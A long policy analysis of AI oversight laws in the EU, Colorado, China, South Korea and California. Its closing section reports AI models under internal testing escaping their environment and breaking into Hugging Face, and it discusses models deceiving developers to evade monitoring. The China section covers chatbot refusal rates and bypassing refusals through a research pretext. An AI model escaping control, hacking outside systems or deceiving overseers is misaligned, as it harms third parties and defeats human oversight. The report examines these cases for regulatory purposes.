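Few laws name a psychological tendency, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. The vendor must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the software. Awareness is a state of mind, so it is unclear how an authority would prove that it was missing, and the easiest way to comply is to display a warning.

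Awareness of automation bias may also not help much. The students in the flight experiment knew they could trust their gauges, and most still followed the computer's wrong advice. A recruiter could likewise pass a quiz on automation bias and still approve everything the system recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk of the bias itself rather than require only awareness.

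Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The awareness duty falls on the vendor, but many causes of automation bias are in the retailer's workplace. The vendor does not set the recruiters' quotas, and it cannot stop a manager from asking for a written justification each time someone overrides a ranking. They propose that technical standards refer to the state of research on automation bias and hold both companies accountable. This would be a clear improvement if the standards named specific measures that an inspector can check, such as hiding the ranking until the recruiter has given her own view. A general reference to "the state of research" would be nearly as hard to apply as the present text.

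### What it would cost to test oversight

Langer, Lazar and Baum's paper on checklists and experiments also appeared as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). With a checklist, an inspector could confirm in an afternoon that a retailer's CV software has a manual, a warning and a stop button, and that its recruiters attended a course. The retailer could meet all of these requirements even if its recruiters never overrode the software.

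A hypothetical example shows how much work the alternative involves. Suppose 5 per cent of the software's rankings are wrong, and the vendor wants to know what share of these errors recruiters catch. A trial with 1,000 CVs would contain about 50 errors and, at five minutes per CV, take about 83 hours of recruiters' time. If they caught 40 of the 50 errors, the measured rate would be 80 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent. Halving that range would take about 4,000 CVs and 333 hours. Somebody would also have to decide which rankings were wrong, and experienced recruiters often disagree about that.

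The vendor could save time by planting more errors. But recruiters who come across a mistake in every third file will probably be more alert than they are at work, so the trial would make oversight look better than it is.

A large vendor could easily spend 83 hours on a trial, but the time becomes a serious objection when the trial has to be repeated. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that oversight depends on its context and that it is unclear when a test needs updating. A result from a retailer with relaxed deadlines may not hold for one with strict quotas, and a new version of the software may make different mistakes. Testing 200 customers separately would take almost 17,000 hours per version. As a compromise, the vendor could run one thorough trial for each major version, and each customer could plant a few errors in its recruiters' normal work.

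Article 14 does not specify which of these tests a company has to pass. Spain's AI supervisor has published a *Human oversight guideline* of more than 30 pages on the article, but the EU intended the detail to come mainly from technical standards.

### How standards were supposed to supply the detail

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left private standards bodies to work out the technical details, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, the Commission asks two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Experts on their joint AI committee draft these "harmonised standards" and agree on them by consensus. The Commission then checks each standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

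A company that follows a harmonised standard cited there gets a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must assume that the company complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. The CV vendor could then show that it took the steps listed in the standard, instead of arguing from scratch that recruiters can "effectively" oversee its software. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. Companies may ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but this is riskier and often more expensive.

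Most providers of software for the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, assess their own products before selling them, so the presumption of conformity matters to them mainly if an authority investigates later. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, have a more immediate reason to follow the harmonised standards, because those that apply them fully can avoid an assessment by an outside body.

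This arrangement gives the people who draft the standards a large say in what effective oversight means. The Commission describes their work as "private" and "market driven and consensus-based". Its seven representatives on the committee can observe and advise but cannot vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the process. It had asked the Commission for documents showing which organisations the experts worked for, and the Commission said it had none. The complaint is hard to assess without that information. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

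### Two missed deadlines and one standard

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the experts began work while legislators were still changing the text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August, which the Commission set when it revised the request in June.

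The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came three years and five months after the first request. The other standards, including any on human oversight, were still in development in October.

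EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "changes everything," should certainly help providers comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing and record-keeping. But a vendor could follow excellent procedures and still produce a screen that recruiters click through without reading. The standard would support that vendor's claim to comply with Article 17, but it would not create a presumption that the vendor complies with Article 14, on human oversight.

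The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and several countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The Commission had released draft guidelines by mid-June, less than two months before the duties were due to start (Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026)).

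If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give companies the same presumption. The Commission had not done so by the summer of 2026. In October it proposed changes to make European standard-setting faster and to involve more small companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

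### New dates for the same duties

The EU postponed the duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July. (The Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May as the date of adoption.)

For the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, the start date moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The regulation did not reword Articles 13, 14, 26 or 86, but it changed some other duties. For example, it moved AI in machinery to separate rules, and it now requires companies only to support their staff's understanding of AI, not to guarantee any particular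 level.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so people have formally had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that it does not yet use any system that is legally high-risk, and it would probably have a good case.

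The preamble justifies the delay on the grounds that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which threatened to increase costs and make the duties harder to apply effectively. The argument is fairly strong. If Article 14 had applied in August 2026, vendors would have had to guess what it required, and in some countries nobody would have been ready to check. Many vendors would probably have bought a checklist from a consultant and then had to redo the work when the standard appeared. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted Article 14's "effectively" differently.

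Critics can fairly reply that the extra time does not make the duty clearer. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, notes that the regulation keeps the Act's core requirements. Article 14 will have the same wording in December 2027 as in 2024, so the delay will help only if the missing standard on oversight exists by then. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards or other support were ready, and no later than the new dates, but the legislators kept only the dates. Fixed dates let companies plan with more confidence, but if the standard is late again, either the duties will apply without it or the EU will have to consider another delay.

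The delay also has a lasting effect on systems that companies launch before the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the European Union regulation, a provider qualifies by having lawfully sold one unit of that type and model. A vendor that launches its CV software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without complying with Article 14. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the new dates give companies 16 more months to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software vendors update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on how authorities interpret "significant".

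### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law covered AI that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required companies that developed or used these systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

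"Reasonable care" is an old phrase from negligence law, where courts ask what a careful person would have done. As with Article 14, though, judges had no body of decisions about AI to draw on. The Colorado law partly made up for this by presuming that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the statute's more specific duties, such as running a risk management programme and assessing each system's impact. A bank would therefore have had a fairly good idea of which documents to prepare, but not how thorough they had to be.

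Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). But the legislature did postpone its start from February to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The AI company xAI has a challenge pending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

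On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which the legislature had passed two days earlier. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. The two laws differ mainly in what companies must do before they make decisions about anyone:

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" one |
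| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice and explanation to the person affected | Required | Required |
| Start date | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new approach as based on disclosure. Companies must tell people that they use the technology and explain refusals. They must also keep records for three years and offer corrections and "meaningful human review", according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The new law has no exemption for small businesses that use the technology, so it is broader in that respect.

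An inspector can check most of this far more easily than whether a company took reasonable care. For example, the company must have a record showing whether a refused applicant received an explanation. But the word "meaningful" caused trouble in Europe, and the new law will give a company with a discriminatory model less reason to find the problem itself. Other discrimination laws still apply, though someone would first have to notice that the model treats groups differently.

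The attorney general must also adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify the disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. The law takes effect that same day, so companies could receive the details with no time to prepare, much as European companies nearly did.

### Vagueness or politics

Vague wording does not explain Colorado's retreat well, because the legislature also repealed the impact assessments, which were among the most concrete parts of the law. If vagueness had been the main problem, legislators could have clarified reasonable care and kept the duties that were easy to check. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's agreement to delay its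 own. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored both Colorado laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time".

Vagueness explains more of the EU's delay than of Colorado's. The Act left so much to technical standards that companies could reasonably say they did not know how to comply without them. Even so, the Commission could have written common specifications but did not, and the delay was part of a wider political effort to reduce the burden of digital rules on business. Legislators also added nothing to Article 14, so clarity was probably not their main concern.

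The two causes also reinforce each other. A company that does not know what will satisfy a duty may budget for the strictest interpretation, which makes the law look more expensive than it needs to be. Opponents can then ask for more time without arguing against human oversight or protection from discrimination. If a standard on human oversight is ready by the end of 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, missing detail will no longer be a convincing reason for the delay.

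## Technical detail set by government: China and South Korea

The European Commission waited more than three years for its first technical standard under the AI Act. China went from broad rules on generative AI to a numerical test in less than eight months. South Korea's government has also written much of the detail for its AI law, but that detail mostly defines which systems the law covers and does not set a pass mark.

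### From "effective measures" to a pass mark

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* on 10 July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public in China. They require providers to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable, which is about as vague as the "effective" oversight in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

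On 29 February 2024, TC260, a technical committee of China's standards authority, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which sets numerical requirements and lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the image of the state, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 range from copyright infringement and defamation to inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

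The table gives the main tests, with results for an invented chatbot:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | 3%: pass |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the risks | 3,880 items (97%): pass |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the risks | 98.5%: pass |
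| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of the risks | 940 answers (94%): pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused | 291 refused (97%): pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%): fail |

The chatbot fails because it refuses too many questions that it should answer. These questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, customs and the political system, so a provider cannot pass by blocking everything that sounds political. This provider must cut those refusals from 24 to 15 or fewer, while still refusing at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions.

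The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps these figures, but only the 90 per cent pass mark for answers and the 5 per cent limit for data sources are in its main text. The other figures in the table are in an appendix marked "for reference". Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

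### How a provider gets approval

The standard is only recommended, so it does not bind anyone by itself. It matters because a provider must file its service with the CAC before launch if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". In practice, this generally covers any generative AI open to the public, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.

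The provider first tests its own model or hires an agency to do so. It then applies through the local CAC office, submitting a safety report, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling data. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign an in-house report, so the authorities know whom to hold responsible if the report is false.

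Officials then run their own tests. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a *Financial Times* report from July 2024 in which an employee of an unnamed AI company in Hangzhou described this stage. A CAC team carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed, and "the reason wasn't very clear", so its staff asked people at other companies and tried to guess what to change. It passed the second time, after a process that took months.

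This is one anonymous account, but it fits other evidence that the published figures are only a starting point. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* cites NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, as advising that local offices often want higher scores. NetEase suggests a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of 97 per cent instead of 95. In Kaplow's terms, a provider must meet a published rule and then an unpublished standard, so a company that passes every test in the table still cannot be sure of approval.

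Small companies can pay vendors to prepare the paperwork. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), given to a writer posing as a student start-up. One vendor offered to write all the materials in 15 working days, with a full refund if the CAC rejected them. The review typically takes two to five months. Some local governments subsidize companies that have filed, which gives companies a reason to want approval beyond avoiding punishment.

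By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The total at the end of 2025 was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration because they use a model that someone else has already filed.

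In China, an application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Anyone can check whether a chatbot is on the official list, whereas nobody outside a New York employer can tell whether its hiring software needed an audit. But the list does not give test scores, and many products still break the rules. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in *人工智能月刊* (2026) that the first phase of a 2026 campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products.

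### What a score of 90 per cent means

Providers write their own test questions. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but contains no instruction to keep those questions out of the final test. A model could therefore learn to handle 2,000 familiar questions and do much worse on new ones. The CAC's own tests reduce this problem because the provider does not know the questions in advance.

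The pass mark also gives every failure the same weight. Seven of the 31 risks concern harm to other people, such as invading their privacy, defaming them or endangering their health. A provider needs only 20 questions on each of these seven, or 140 in a bank of 2,000, so a random draw of 1,000 would include about 70. A model that got all 70 wrong and everything else right would score 93 per cent and pass.

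Political content and discrimination get much more attention. Each of the 17 risks in those two categories needs at least 50 questions, and the blocked keywords and the refusal tests need to cover only those risks. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's bottom line. It also requires no deliberate attempts to trick the model into giving a forbidden answer, so a model could refuse a direct question and answer the same question when a user claims to be doing academic research. (Providers must also monitor what users type, which may catch some of this.)

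The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The national standard dropped the passage. A Chinese provider can therefore fully meet the standard without producing evidence about the dangers that most concern researchers who study the most capable models.

Officials can also verify the figures more easily for a chatbot's answers than for its training data. They can put their own questions to the chatbot, but they depend largely on the company's records to check what data it was trained on. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data are difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use forbidden data and conceal it.

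### Explanation without a test

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover services such as video feeds, search rankings and online shops. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) summarises the main duties. Providers whose algorithms could influence public opinion must file them and carry out a security assessment. Providers must also let users turn off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them.

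An inspector can test the off switch by pressing it and seeing whether the feed changes, but the duty to explain has no comparable test. A video app could write that it recommends videos "based on your interests and viewing history". That is true of nearly every video app and would not help a user understand why she keeps seeing advertisements for diet pills.

The Chinese authorities can be very precise about what users should see. Under the national standard for generative AI, users must have a convenient way to stop a provider from training on what they type, for example an option within four clicks of the main screen. But the same standard calls for only "summary information" about the models and algorithms behind a service. The authorities could have required a recommendation service to name the three facts about a user that most affected her feed, much as American lenders name the principal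 reasons for refusing credit.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and is closer to the EU's AI Act than to China's rules. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo lists these areas in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). They include health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loan decisions and the assessment of school pupils. A presidential decree can add others.

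Under Article 34, a company responsible for high-impact AI must manage the system's risks, protect users and arrange for people to supervise it. The company must also have a plan to explain the main criteria behind the system's results and summarize its training data. The Act and its enforcement decree require the company to publish contact details for the people in charge of supervision.

The duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible, so a company with a very complicated model may argue that it has to explain less. To meet the duty, a company must have a plan for giving explanations and carry it out. An inspector can ask to see the plan but cannot tell from it whether a rejected job applicant received reasons she could understand. The inspector can also easily check the supervisor's contact details, but cannot tell from them whether the supervisor ever corrects a mistake.

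Before launch, a company must decide for itself whether its system is high-impact. Government guidelines set a two-step test. The system must fall within one of the listed areas, and its effects must be serious enough. Seriousness depends partly on what would happen if the system malfunctioned and how much a human actually intervenes. Lee contrasts software that corrects spelling in CVs with software that scores and ranks applicants, which in practice decides who is rejected.

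Lee expects that considering human involvement will not recreate the loophole that the word "solely" opened in the GDPR. If a recruiter just copies the software's ranking, her name on the approval form is unlikely to keep the system out of the high-impact category, and a screen with only an "approve" button would be evidence that her review was a formality. This is a lawyer's reading of the guidelines, and no court has yet confirmed it.

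Lee also advises companies to record why they decided a system was not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they considered the question. Such a record would give an inspector a specific claim to check, something New York's inspectors lack. A company that is still unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for a ruling.

### The first year in South Korea

South Korea's government has promised not to investigate or fine companies under the Act for at least a year. The duties already apply, but for now a company that ignores them risks little, and there is no enforcement record to learn from.

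Most of the early evidence is about confusion. Cho (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content. Companies were also still unsure what counted as high-impact, according to Cho. A company that asks how to label its images is at least trying to comply, so enquiries are not a bad sign in themselves.

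It is also unclear whom the Act binds. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer at the same firm as Lee Keun-woo, explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that a company does not fall under the Act merely because its employees use AI to summarise documents. But *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (Park, 2026) reports that a business federation has complained that AI for internal use faces the same rules as AI for customers, and has asked for 19 changes to the rules. Hiring software is a difficult case because employers use it internally but it affects people outside the company. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim, 2026) reports that another lawyer criticised the Act in November for leaving unclear who bears which duty.

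The South Korean government is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minimum grace period also ends that January, so fines could become possible before companies have the new criteria. Legislators may also change the Act itself. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would extend the high-impact category to software that assigns work to employees, and another would exempt minor AI edits to images from labelling.

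### Whether official detail makes duties effective

China's rules have changed how products behave. The *Financial Times* found in 2024 that most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The numerical pass marks are probably only part of the reason. A provider cannot legally launch without approval, and officials put questions to the model themselves, so a company with perfect paperwork still fails if its chatbot gives prohibited answers. If the CAC had published the same pass marks but let providers report their own scores after launch, the result might have been much more like that of New York's audits.

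Technical detail from government therefore makes a duty easier to verify, but it makes the duty effective only if the test measures the right thing and failing it has consequences. China's test meets both conditions for political censorship. It does much less for privacy, because a model can fail every privacy question and still pass the test. South Korea has explained at some length which systems its duties cover, but it has not said how good an explanation or a supervisor must be, and nobody yet faces a penalty for getting either wrong.

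Speed is the clearest advantage of having government supply the detail. Chinese providers had figures to work from within months, and the authorities can revise them without waiting for a court case or a new statute. Governments could also set figures for human oversight, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch, but neither China nor South Korea has set such a figure.

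## Frontier developers held to their own frameworks: California, New York and Illinois

China's authorities wrote the tests that a chatbot must pass, while California leaves most of that work to the companies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers of the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. In the law's first year, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk ratings that its own rules describe. Two of OpenAI's models also broke into another company's systems, and the state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

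### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (100 trillion trillion), counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

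Outsiders can often only estimate how much computing a model took. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found only three models with public estimates above the threshold in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much computing they used. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, with a preference for ones that outsiders can verify.

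A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

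The framework must cover ten topics. For each one, the developer describes its own approach, so the law decides what the document is about and the developer decides nearly everything else:

| Topic that the law requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | How dangerous a model must be to cross one, and how to test it |
| Safeguards for models that cross a threshold | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
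| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, and how much remaining risk to accept |
| Assessment by third parties | Which outsiders to involve, when, and how much access to give them |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Which protections to use against theft |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | What to assess, and what counts as a problem |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The other topics are technical standards, updates to the framework, incident response and internal governance.

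The developer must then comply with the framework it has written. This arrangement does not quite fit Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards. The content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit, but it is set by the developer that must follow it. A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

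When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

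All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised information about them each year from January 2027.

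The whistleblower rules in *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full in the AGORA database, prohibit retaliation against "covered employees" who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a concealed test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which still protects people who report legal violations.

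Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so it is unclear what they risk by failing to report an incident.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designated it the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes three tiers of increasing danger. For example, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it performs roughly like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection across a variety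 of tests.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not assigned tiers to any of its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards, in which OpenAI describes how it tested each model, did not mention the tiers or contain sections on the four categories.

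OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level under that framework, so readers of the system card could learn roughly what they would have learned from a cyber tier. They could not learn the equivalent for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess it, according to the Midas Project.

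Forlini describes the May framework as a commitment to give every new model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI's wording is looser. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. It also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI could argue that it was not yet practicable to give Astra a loss-of-control tier. That argument would be awkward, because the framework also provides for reviewing the tiers in each category before the company accepts any remaining risk.

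Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it did internally. If it gave Astra a loss-of-control tier but left the tier out of the system card, it may have followed its framework but probably broke SB 53's requirement to publish the results of its assessments. If it never considered a tier, it had no result to publish but probably broke its own framework. If it considered one and recorded why a tier would not be practicable, it may have complied with both the framework and the publication requirement. The system card would look the same in all three cases, much as the absence of an audit from a New York employer's website could mean either a violation or an exemption.

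The Midas Project cannot demand the internal records or sue OpenAI. If the attorney general sued and a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

The dispute shows one advantage of SB 53 over vaguer laws. The Midas Project could compare a published commitment with three published system cards and point to a specific gap, which would have been impossible under a general duty to manage catastrophic risk responsibly. But the gap exists only because OpenAI chose to describe tiers. As Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told *Fortune*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

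### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

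This looks like the kind of event that SB 53 was meant to bring to the state's attention. One of the ten topics in a framework is the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. But the state said that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in fits none of them easily:

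| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury | The reported harm was a security breach, not an injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The reported harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but again without a reported injury |
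| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Possible, depending on what the models did and what OpenAI was testing |

When no harm has resulted, the definition can cover an incident only if the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The models plainly got past OpenAI's controls, but if they did so simply by finding a weakness in the test environment, they did not deceive OpenAI.

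The exception for tests covers only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, so a test of some other skill would not excuse the company from reporting. The last condition, materially greater catastrophic risk, is a matter of judgement. A model that breaks into a real company without being told to seems to meet it fairly well, though a lawyer could argue that access to one company's systems falls far short of a billion-dollar loss. The state's conclusion is therefore clearly right about the parts of the definition that require harm, but more debatable about deception.

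It mattered less that OpenAI had not released the models, because SB 53 does not restrict incident reports to released models, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. The main obstacle was the law's definition of a reportable incident. Most of it depends on how much harm an incident did, so a serious near miss does not count. By comparison, the EU's code of practice for such models sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to CSIS.

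In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

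OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in and, because it includes the word "could", some failed attempts. It would be easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", since investigators can usually establish whether a model got past a company's security and what it could read there. But the definition is closely fitted to the incident that prompted it, and might not cover a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, or one that escaped and deleted another company's files without reading anything confidential.

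Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A shorter deadline alone would not have made a difference in July, because no deadline applies to an incident outside the definition.

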